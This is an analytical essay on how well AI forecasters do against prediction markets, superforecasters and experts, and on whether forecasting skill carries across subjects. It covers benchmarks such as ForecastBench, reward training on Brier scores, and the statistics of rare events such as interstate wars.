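Many political questions already have a public probability. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 43 cents implies a chance of about 43%. Before the US Federal Reserve met in January 2026, the price on Kalshi, another prediction market, implied a 99% chance of no change in interest rates (Fortune, 2026). A program with no forecasting ability could copy that number and get a Brier score of 0.0001 if rates didn't change.

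On ForecastBench's market questions, both the superforecasters and the language models saw the market price, so the finding that the two groups had reached equal accuracy doesn't show how much either added to the price. Repeating the price is a bit like a persistence forecast of the weather. A learned weather model also starts from an estimate that others produced, the analysis, but it would have no skill if it returned the analysis unchanged. The price is a much harder baseline to beat than persistence, though, because traders have already tried to look ahead.

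### The score for pure copying

The organisers of ForecastBench record each market's price when they put a question set together, and forecasts are due ten days later. Once a question resolves, they compare the forecaster with the market as it stood on the due date:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the due-date price

A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. To turn the average into a Brier Index, they add back C, the market's own average Brier score, which stood at 0.0769 in August 2026:

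index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score))

Someone who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. But forecasters see an older price, which is slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions with both prices on record, *The Copier Line* gives a Brier score of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the due-date price. Adding the 0.0076 difference to C gives an index of 70.93, which a forecaster would get in August by just copying the displayed price.

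The superforecasters were 4.67 points above that line, and Cassi's system was 5.67 above it. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 were at or below it.

### 527 forecasters against the market

*The Copier Line* also tested whether luck could explain the gap between each of 527 forecasters and the market. It found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, two looked significantly better, and chance alone would produce about two among the roughly 90 forecasters whose true advantage could be zero. Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017.

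The analysis still treats these two results as meaningful because other people had singled both out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench recruited for their earlier record. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for ranking high on largely the same questions. The superforecasters' result, however, comes from only 57 questions, and its margin of error runs from almost no advantage to an advantage of 0.035.

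The test behind the figure of 442 is a little harsher than it sounds. It uses the due-date price, so a forecaster who copied the older price would be slightly behind and could end up among the 442. Many of the questions also left little room for improvement, since half had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 3% and a forecaster knows the true chance is 1%, her expected improvement in Brier score is (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004.

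### Taking the price away

ForecastBench's organisers run their baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, the median index was 51.5, barely better than an uninformed guess. With it, the median was 68.1, below the 70.93 for simply copying the price. The corresponding Brier scores, where lower is better, are roughly 0.235, 0.102 and 0.085. The models got most of their accuracy from the price, and on balance their adjustments to it reduced accuracy. These baseline models lack the tools and scaffolding of the competition entries, so the result doesn't apply to the best systems.

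*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) presented an updated ForecastBench in October 2025, in which GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101. According to remarks by the ForecastBench team, reprinted in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and it gave the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions. The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, because two good forecasters of the same events will mostly agree without copying.

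A language model can fairly use the market price, as the superforecasters did. One of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. A sensible forecaster starts from the price and departs from it only with good reason, so a model should be judged on whether its departures make the forecast more accurate.

A rough experiment on the 2026 US midterm elections had similar results. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) had ten chatbots read the polls and betting markets two weeks before the vote, and all ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate. Without the polls and markets, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep it. One answer from each chatbot about one election is weak evidence, and polls are information that any forecaster should use.

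### Information that the price lacks

A forecaster can score worse than the market and still add information that the price lacks. Suppose a bot forecasts sport badly but correctly predicts some court rulings that traders get wrong. It would score worse than the market overall, but combining its forecasts with the price would give better predictions than the price alone.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured this kind of contribution on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, with 370,972 forecasts from models that the organisers re-ran in each round. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then another that also uses the model's forecast:

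added information = average of ln(probability of the actual outcome, from price and forecast) − average of ln(probability of the actual outcome, from price alone)

This measure is Metaculus's head-to-head score divided by 100. The language models added about 0.001, or a tenth of a point on Metaculus's scale. If the price alone gave the actual outcome 60%, adding a language model's forecast would raise that to about 60.1%. The models of 2026 added no more than those of 2023.

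Superforecasters added about 0.09, enough to raise 60% to nearly 66%. This estimate is much less certain because it comes from 23 people who each answered about 28 market questions in a single round in July 2024. An extra input nearly always improves the fit to past data, even if the input is noise, and the average improvement from noise is about 1/(2N) for N questions. That is 0.018 for 28 questions, compared with 0.002 for 250. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount from everyone's score, but the formula is only approximate for such small samples. On the questions that both groups answered, the superforecasters' lead over the models was 0.087, with a margin of error from 0.004 to 0.177. They probably added more than the models of 2024, but how much more is very uncertain.

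Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems itself, so it has some interest in showing that ordinary models aren't enough. Its main result also leaves out the outside teams' scaffolded systems, which are the ones that have matched human forecasters. Those systems added 0.004 on average, but almost all of that gain disappears without the single best round.

### A system that improved on the price

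*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) provides the best evidence that a language model can improve on the market. Murphy's system works in up to ten steps, whereas many bots collect articles and then reason about them once. It keeps a short written record of a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side, and the questions that remain open. The probability starts at 50%. At each step, the language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or opening a page, and updates the record. The system averages five independent runs and then corrects the result for over- or underconfidence, separately for each source of questions.

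One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the system found that the site used static map images instead of Google's maps, which update automatically, and lowered its estimate of the chance that the name would appear in time. Traders in a small market might easily miss a detail like this.

Murphy tested the system on 200 market questions from two dates in autumn 2025. The market price alone had a Brier Index of 81.5, and the system with access to the price had 85.2. These correspond to Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.022, so the system removed about a third of the market's error. None of the four outside systems in the comparison, including Cassi's at 82.0, was significantly better than the price. Without the price, the system scored 77.1, so it was less accurate than the market on its own but added information that improved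 the market's estimate.

The test was a backtest, so its results call for caution. Murphy filtered out pages from after the forecast date, and an audit put the remaining leakage at about 1.5%. The system's advantage is also small, so a few leaked or lucky answers could produce much of it. On 200 questions, the gap between 0.034 and 0.022 is what a forecaster would gain by being correctly certain of three events to which the market gave 10%. Removing the written record lowered the system's overall index on all 400 questions, including dataset questions, by 3.0 points, and removing web search lowered it by 4.6. These drops are good evidence that the step-by-step method helps the system, but not that the system would beat live markets.

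### Interest-rate decisions

Market forecasts of central-bank decisions are hard to beat because traders in interest-rate futures have large sums at stake. In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market. According to the system's own explanation, its forecast for the April 2026 meeting relied heavily on market-based trackers, and the newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. This account of the results comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

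The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test covered only about a dozen decisions, most of them fairly predictable. A system that mostly repeats the market would likely tie with it, but a better system would also be hard to distinguish from the market on so few cases.

Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90%. The cut came, but their certainty improved their score only slightly. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect, a 92% forecast scores 0.0064 if the event happens, while a 100% forecast scores 1 if it doesn't. Good Judgment's other example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung towards no further rate rises and its superforecasters, correctly, hardly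 changed their forecasts. It argues that an AI system that relies on market trackers will repeat the market's mistakes at such times. This is plausible, although a company can choose which episodes to mention.

Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* gives more systematic figures, for meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better), and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days. The comparison covers 1,756 daily forecasts, but these are far from independent, because a team that is right about a meeting will usually be ahead on most of the days before it. The meaningful sample size is the number of meetings, which is much smaller. Markets also copy one another. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* reports that Polymarket's odds on the Fed simply followed futures prices.

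### The Senate races of 2026

Good Judgment also compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the election on 3 November 2026. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) gives an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Good Judgment published these scores while Alaska was still counting votes, and assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win there. The Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), and she received 50.2% of first choices in the completed count (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*), so the scores are final.

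The superforecasters' error was about 15% lower than the market's. The table shows the chance each gave the Democrat in five races, all of which the Democrat won, and how much larger Polymarket's squared error was.

| State | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Polymarket's extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
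| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

These five races account for the whole gap, since Polymarket was more accurate in Maine, Nebraska and Alaska. In all five, the superforecasters were more confident in the Democrat, and Democrats did very well that year. Polling errors tend to go the same way in many states at once, so the 16 races are closer to one independent test than to 16. If the polls had overstated the Democrats, the same forecasts would probably have been less accurate than the market's.

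Other comparisons from the same election suggest that the market is easier to beat early in the campaign. In an analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), the New York Times found that prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign, but did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date. Good Judgment therefore beat the market when the market was relatively strong. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that his own statistical forecasts were better calibrated than Kalshi and Polymarket. Like Good Judgment, he is promoting his own product.

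People and statistical models sometimes improve on a market price, so language models that only match it may be missing something that others can find. None of this evidence comes from testing a language model against the market.

### Trading as a test

Trading tests a forecaster directly against the price. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance and can buy a $1 contract on it at 43 cents expects to make 7 cents, less fees. A forecaster who only copies the price expects to lose the fees. Unlike a backtest, trading happens in real time, so the outcome can't leak into the forecast.

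There seems to be little public evidence on whether AI forecasters can trade profitably. Alexander names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen as startups that sell AI forecasts, but he bases his claim that AI now equals top human forecasters on ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, not on profits. None of the three startups appears to have published an audited trading record. A company with a profitable system might keep it secret, so the lack of published records is not strong evidence that they can't make money.

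Reported profits would also need careful reading. Firms that lose money have no reason to announce it, so the published cases would be the successful ones. A program can also profit by reacting to a news report seconds before other traders do, which takes speed but little foresight. The most informative record would come from a company that promised, before it began trading, to publish every position and all fees.

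### Political scientists, a crowd and three AI systems

Expert opinion is the natural baseline for the many political questions that have no market. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a comparison made in July and August 2026 by Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy. The group asked 568 political scientists for the probability of six events that would damage democracy, such as the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. It compared their answers with forecasts from the Metaculus community and from the AI systems of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, three companies that sell forecasts. It also compared the community and the AI systems on several dozen other questions.

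Experts had been too pessimistic in earlier surveys, so the researchers adjusted the experts' median forecasts to match how often such events had happened in the past. After that, all the forecasts roughly agreed on some questions, but the AI systems' forecasts differed from the rest on others. The adjusted expert forecast was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The Metaculus community gave 17%, and the AI systems gave 26% to 42%. The Metaculus community was the outlier on whether the administration would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028, giving a 45% chance when the experts and AI systems ranged from 11% to 24%.

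The AI systems' clearest contribution was finding things that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian government post in 2025 or 2026. The Metaculus community gave this 7%. Preseen's system gave 100% and FutureSearch's gave 99%, because Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for the House of Representatives within six months of leaving active duty, which met the criteria. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled another question, which the community had put at 13%. Metaculus then resolved both as yes. In a market, a trader who knew that a contract priced at 7 cents was already certain to pay a dollar could make a large profit without predicting anything.

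The same habit also led to mistakes in four other cases, where Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave high probabilities because they treated past events as meeting the criteria, but Bright Line Watch judged the evidence insufficient. Preseen gave a 98% chance that some state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the Metaculus community gave 3%. Bot makers had already told Metaculus that misreading criteria causes catastrophic misses, and these errors came from commercial systems with strong tournament records.

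The community and the median AI forecast agreed much more closely on questions about 2027 and 2028, which had not yet begun, than on questions about 2025 and 2026. The correlation was 0.88 for the later years and 0.30 for the earlier ones. Part of the agreement about the later years arose because everyone expects events that have just occurred, such as mass pardons of the president's allies, to occur again. Among questions about kinds of events that had not yet happened, the correlation was 0.65.

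The forecasts also came from different dates. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's to 16 June and the community's to 11 August, so some disagreement may only reflect eight more weeks of news. Nobody can say yet who was more accurate overall, because most of the unresolved questions about 2026 close on 31 December and the rest run until the end of 2028.

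## Whether a language model's skill carries from one subject to another

A language model can forecast on any subject, so researchers can test directly whether its skill is general by comparing one system's scores on questions about health, elections, sport and the weather. The best bots matched professional forecasters in tournament totals, but these totals average over all subjects, so they don't show whether skill carries over from one to another. Scores by subject vary widely, but part of the variation comes from how researchers chose the questions.

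### The same models on nine subjects

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 yes-or-no questions about nine subjects. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, using only material published before then. They could search an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date, and the live web, where another language model withheld pages that seemed to contain later information. For comparison, they also answered the questions without any sources.

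With both sources, the Brier Index averaged over the eight models was 63.2 for health, 49.8 for weather and 49.1 for culture. An uninformed guess scores 50, so the models did no better than guessing on weather and culture. Nine of the 13 weather questions resolved yes, and answering with that base rate, 69%, every time would have scored about 54, higher than the models' average.

The table gives the number of questions in each subject, the share that resolved yes, and how much the average index changed when the models could search.

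| Subject | Questions | Resolved yes | Change with news archive | Change with archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 77 | 62% | +4.5 | +4.3 |
| Economy | 65 | 49% | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Politics | 33 | 73% | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Technology | 27 | 78% | +3.5 | +6.3 |
| Health | 24 | 62% | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| Sports | 17 | 53% | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Culture | 16 | 69% | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | 60% | −2.3 | −0.7 |
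| Weather | 13 | 69% | +1.3 | +4.3 |

Searching helped most on technology questions, probably because many of them ask whether a company will do what it has announced, and the company's own pages give the best evidence. Geopolitics was the only subject in which searching lowered the average score. One model's score fell 5.6 points on these questions with the archive, and another's fell 4.8 points with both sources. Wang and colleagues suggest that news about an unresolved crisis is mostly commentary and competing predictions, so reading more of it adds little evidence.

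Models that read more pages tended to gain more from searching, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without sources, but it read less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points. Kimi K3 read between six and seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points. Thorough research may therefore be a general skill that helps in most subjects, though eight models are too few to be confident.

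The smaller subjects have too few questions for a reliable ranking. Suppose a forecaster's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical for moderately confident forecasts. The average over 13 questions has a margin of error of about 0.11. The models' Brier score on weather was about 0.25, so their long-run score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.36, or from 62 to 40 on the index. Averaging over eight models reduces the uncertainty only slightly, because the models tend to miss the same questions. On 28 of the 287 questions, no model did better than a forecast of 50% would have.

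A single question can noticeably change the average error on a subject. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. A forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.81, which adds 0.05 to the average over 16 culture questions, or about a fifth of the models' total error on culture.

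### Why weather questions defeat a general model

Learned weather models forecast well because they start from millions of numbers describing the current atmosphere. The language models in this test had a search tool and a page reader but could not run a weather model or even a short program. The live-web filter probably also removed most official forecasts, because it checked for current values and weather services keep updating the same pages.

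The weather questions also asked how a month's weather would compare with the same month of 2025 or with the official long-run normal, which weather models can't predict well. Across all nine subjects, the median question closed 62 days after the forecast date, far beyond the roughly two weeks that daily weather forecasts can cover.

A forecaster who used only climate records could still have had some skill. If last August was hotter than 90% of Augusts in some place, the chance that this August will be hotter still is about 10%, ignoring any warming trend. In general, if last year's value was higher than a fraction u of past years, the chance of beating it is 1 − u, and the expected Brier score of someone who says so is u(1 − u). Averaged over all values of u between 0 and 1, this is

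∫ u(1 − u) du = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

or about 0.167, which is an index of 59. This applies only to questions that used last year's value as the threshold. The official normal is near the middle of the range, so climate records help less there. But a score of 49.8 suggests that the models used the records badly, or never found them.

The low score is less informative because the agent that wrote the weather questions may have seen the outcomes. A single language-model agent wrote all of these questions some time after 1 July, while searching the open web. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could see the outcomes of some questions in the set. An agent that can see the results might favour surprising ones, which would make the subject look harder than it is. The same problem could affect geopolitics, sports, culture and part of health. For the other four subjects, the agents used only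 sources from before 1 July.

### Geopolitics, sport and the easy "no"

Karkar and Chopra (2026) also found large differences between subjects in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, which tested older models. They took 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 on each of six subjects, from Polymarket, Metaculus and the forecasting site Manifold. Four models answered without searching for news. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports, so it seemed fairly good at forecasting geopolitics and worse at forecasting sports than always answering 50% would be.

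Easy "no" answers could explain most of this difference. Many geopolitical questions are about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. If 4 of the 25 geopolitical questions resolved yes, answering 16% to all of them would give a Brier score of 0.134, slightly better than GPT-5's. In sports, where the two sides are often evenly matched, the equivalent baseline is close to 0.25. On that assumption, GPT-5 would have shown no skill at either, scoring −0.04 on geopolitics and −0.12 on sports relative to these baselines.

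Karkar and Chopra give no base rates for their subjects, but the share of correct answers fits this explanation. Three of the four models, including GPT-5, got 84% of the geopolitical questions right, and the fourth got 88%. A model that always answered no would also get 84% if 4 of 25 questions resolved yes. Scores for models from three companies would probably differ more if the models had assessed each question individually.

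Some of the other scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. A correct yes-or-no answer should come with a probability of at least 50% for what happened, so its squared error is at most 0.25, and the error of a wrong answer is at most 1. The worst possible score for someone who is right 88% of the time is therefore

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

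The models had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. The impossible score probably arose because the scoring sometimes treated high confidence in a "no" as a high probability of yes. A model that correctly answered "no" with 85% confidence would then have an error of 0.72 instead of 0.02. GPT-5's scores are possible, but the same mistake might have affected them too.

### How news introduces errors

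When Karkar and Chopra gave the models ten news excerpts per question, GPT-5's score improved on sports (from 0.28 to 0.23) and finance (from 0.26 to 0.23) but worsened on entertainment (from 0.24 to 0.27). With 25 questions per subject, changes this small could be due to chance, so the individual mistakes are more informative than the averages.

In one case, a model without news correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index was unlikely to be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, but changed its answer to yes after reading headlines about record highs and strategists' higher targets. In another, a model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but switched after reading headlines that such a rise was likely, even though the question required the tariffs to be in force.

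In a third mistake, the model confused MATS, an academic programme, with the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The question asked whether applications for the programme would open in March, but the news search mostly found pages about the trucking show.

Newer models still make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a question on whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September 2026. The head of the programme had recently said that the launch would come at the end of the year or later. Models with only the news archive put the probability of a launch by the deadline at 40% or less. With web search instead, four models put it between 50% and 75%, and at least two of them relied on a specific launch window relayed on social media over the programme head's vaguer but more reliable statement.

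News can also correct a wrong first guess. Without sources, the models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave interest rates unchanged in July 2026, because it had held them many times in a row. After reading news of a split vote and hints from the governor, every model gave at most 30%, and the bank raised rates. Searching fixed the forecasts on 41 questions where the models had done worse than a 50% guess, and spoiled 11 others. News may have helped more with economics than with geopolitics because central banks publish their reasoning before they act, while governments in a crisis often hide theirs.

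### Reasoning about science and forecasting it

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, which are strong at scientific reasoning, can also forecast scientific progress. The test covered 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields, with several kinds of question about each. One kind gave a scientific problem and four possible methods, and the model had to choose the method that would solve it. Another gave a specific result and asked whether anyone would achieve it by a certain date. For half of the test, in effect, Wu, Lu and colleagues altered the result so that the right answer became no.

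GPT-5.4 chose the right method 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted whether a result would occur 49.1% of the time, no better than a coin toss and worse than always answering no (57%). None of the six models scored above 52.6% on these predictions.

In one example, the real advance was a drug that made opioid painkillers work better in mice without increasing side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by December 2025, because such a specific finding was unlikely. The model answered yes to an altered version in which the drug did not improve pain relief.

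The gap between 79% and 49% probably overstates how badly reasoning carries over to forecasting. The question about methods assumes that someone will solve the problem, so it leaves out the hardest part of a forecast. On the question about results, GPT-5.4 was about equally bad, at roughly 50%, at telling real results from altered ones when the results were published before its training data ended and it could have known about them. Its failure on later results may therefore reflect the wording of the questions as much as an inability to predict.

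The models also tended to predict advances too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and more than two years for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution, but their collection contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, which would make even a perfect forecaster seem to predict too late. Suppose each of many possible advances has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The correct median forecast for each is about three years away, but a collection made after two years would contain only advances that arrived earlier than that.

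Given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, human participants correctly predicted whether a result would occur 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40%. This is some evidence that the questions are answerable. However, many of the results had already appeared when the participants took part, and some people may have half-remembered them despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model. GPT-5.4 was much better at choosing methods, but no better at predicting whether results would occur.

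### A million forecasts by crowds

Crowd forecasts can also be tested for skill that holds across subjects, and there is far more data on them. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University studied 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects, and published the results in PNAS in October 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, reports that this calibration appears early, when information is still scarce.

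Calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language NEWSru.co.il report on the study. Calibration error stayed small after that, while accuracy kept improving, mostly because the crowds got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't (resolution, in the Brier score's decomposition).

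The crowds overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events involving elections. A bias has to be large to raise a Brier score much. If events given a 20% chance happen 15% of the time, the bias adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to an error of about 0.13. The same bias could matter much more to a government weighing a small chance of war against the high cost of preparing for one.

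The bias about war may be part of a more general one. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reviews earlier research on markets' general tendency to overprice long shots and underprice favourites. Most contracts on wars and invasions are probably long shots, so this tendency alone could make crowds look too pessimistic about conflict. Comparing conflict contracts with equally unlikely contracts on other subjects would test whether the bias is specific to war.

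Different people trade on elections and on technology, so good calibration in twelve subjects doesn't show that any one forecaster's skill carries over. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides better evidence on individuals, using people's forecasts of the results of 100 social science projects. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and expertise in a field didn't make forecasts in that field more accurate. This suggests that forecasting skill is partly general, at least within social science.

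### Training on outcomes

Developers can try to teach this skill directly by rewarding a model for accurate forecasts. They collect questions about events that happened after the model's training data ended, so that it can't have learned the answers in training. The model researches each question in an archive of dated news and gives its probabilities. Its reward is minus its Brier score, so a smaller error earns a higher reward. Developers have the model attempt each question several times and adjust its weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely.

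The Brier score is proper, so the model's average reward is highest when its forecast equals the true probability. A single event can't show whether 70% was right, but over thousands of events a model that assigns 70% too often will lose reward.

A common detail of this training spoils the incentive. Many developers divide the rewards for each group of attempts by their standard deviation, which keeps the rewards on a similar scale. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that this can shift the probability the model learns to report. If the true chance of yes is q, training then pushes the forecast towards

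target = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

where σ₁ is the spread of rewards when the event happens and σ₀ is the spread when it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 20% and the attempts all give forecasts close to 20%. A small change in the forecast then changes the squared error four times as much if the event happens, because the forecast is four times as far from 1 as from 0. So σ₁ is four times σ₀, and the target is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%. As forecasts fall towards 6%, the ratio grows and the target falls further, so the model becomes more and more overconfident. When the researchers left out this division, the probabilities improved, while the share of questions on which the model's favourite outcome was correct barely changed.

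They built AlphaBet by training GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available model, on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts at several dates for each. They tested it on 230 later Polymarket events and on FutureX, a separate benchmark. Many of these questions have more than two possible outcomes, and the Brier score here adds up the errors over all of them, so it can be as high as 2. The table also gives the score for treating every outcome as equally likely.

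| Test | Equal chances | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later Polymarket events | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| FutureX | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

Skill, measured against a forecast of equal chances, rose from 0.05 to 0.19 on Polymarket and from 0.10 to 0.22 on FutureX. The FutureX gain is more interesting because the model had not trained on questions from that benchmark. But FutureX, like Polymarket, consists of questions about public events that a model can research in the news, so the gain is evidence that skill carries over to a new set of questions and only weak evidence that it carries over to a new subject.

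*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the collection of events and dated news that AlphaBet uses. Its simpler training method, in which a model learns from recorded examples of research and forecasting instead of from rewards, also improved forecasts of later events. In the paper's main comparison, all twelve models without this training trailed the market, which had a Brier score of 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model.

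Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best models did about as well as Polymarket on 54 questions without seeing its prices. The two results may be compatible, because a price is easier to match when few people have traded on it. Half of the Polymarket markets that Wang and colleagues used had a total trading volume of about $10,000 or less, while Forecast-Dojo includes only events with regular trading.

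OpenForesight, a 2025 project by Chandak and colleagues, trained small models on questions that a language model had generated from news articles. The project reported that the resulting gains in calibration carried over to other popular benchmarks, which is the most direct claim that calibration generalises. Questions generated from news need careful cleaning, though. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 40% of the questions OpenForesight selected contained the answer before the project edited them.

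Other evidence suggests that calibration often doesn't carry over. In the test on scientific advances, Wu and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right. GPT-5.4's gap was about 3 percentage points when it chose between methods, but every model had a gap of at least 16 points when it predicted whether a result would occur. Calibration therefore didn't carry over even between two kinds of question about the same advances. The crowds' biases also differ by subject, since lowering every probability slightly would improve forecasts of conflict but worsen forecasts of elections.

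### The tests nobody seems to have run

The obvious experiment is to train a model on outcomes in some subjects, such as elections, company results and court rulings, then test it on another, such as wars, and compare it with an identical model trained on wars. If the first model did nearly as well as the second, governments would have a reason to trust a model's success in subjects with many resolved questions when they ask it about subjects with few. AlphaBet and Forecast-Dojo both divide their events by date, which prevents leakage but doesn't separate subjects.

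In an easier test, which DellaVigna and Vivalt ran on people, researchers could score many systems in each subject and check whether those that do well in one also do well in others. This would need more questions than existing benchmarks have. With the same spread of squared errors as before, detecting a Brier difference of 0.05 between two subjects takes about 120 questions per subject, and none of the nine subjects in Wang and colleagues' test has that many.

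The comparison between weather and politics also lacks a test. A language model could use the news and a learned weather model's output to forecast storms, floods and the evacuations they cause. Comparing its accuracy on the evacuations with that of a model given only the news would measure how much skill at physical prediction adds to a social forecast.

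## Rare events and changing rules

Forecasting is harder when few comparable events have happened, and harder still when the process that produces the events changes. Forecasters call a lasting change in that process a regime change, which need not involve a change of government. Both problems affect weather forecasting as well as political forecasting, but weather forecasters have far more cases to learn from, and the laws of physics stay the same.

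### 57,000 states of the atmosphere and 95 wars

Many learned weather models train on data from 1979 to 2017. At one state every six hours, that is about 57,000 states of the whole atmosphere. These states aren't independent, because the weather at noon resembles the weather at six in the morning, but each one contains many separate weather systems.

The standard list of wars between states, from the Correlates of War Project, has 95 entries for 1816 to 2007. The project has not extended the list since, so Russia's war in Ukraine isn't on it, and a current total would be roughly a hundred. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) applied the project's own criteria and found that more than 30% of the 95 entries needed correcting on at least one key point, such as who started the war, who won it, or whether it happened at all.

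The wars also differ from one another much more than the weather states do. The list begins in 1823, when France invaded Spain with muskets and cavalry, and ends in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq with guided missiles. Only the 1999 war between India and Pakistan was fought between two nuclear-armed states.

### What 30 cases can show

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often a certain kind of border crisis leads to war, and finds 30 past crises, none of which did. If the true chance is p and the crises are independent, the probability of seeing no war in any of them is

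(1 − p)³⁰

If the chance of war in each crisis were 10%, thirty crises in a row would end peacefully about 4% of the time. Statisticians usually keep any value that would produce the observed result at least 5% of the time, which here means anything up to 9.5%. The true chance of war in each crisis could therefore be close to 10%, even though none of the thirty led to war.

When no war occurs in a set of cases, the upper limit on the chance of war is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the chance is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a war, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that interstate wars have started once every 1.91 years on average, so collecting 300 wars would take nearly six centuries.

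A forecaster who needs a single number can use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary war and one imaginary peaceful outcome to the record and gives 1/32, or about 3%. That is a reasonable guess, but the data fit 0.3% or 9% nearly as well, and a government might prepare very differently for each.

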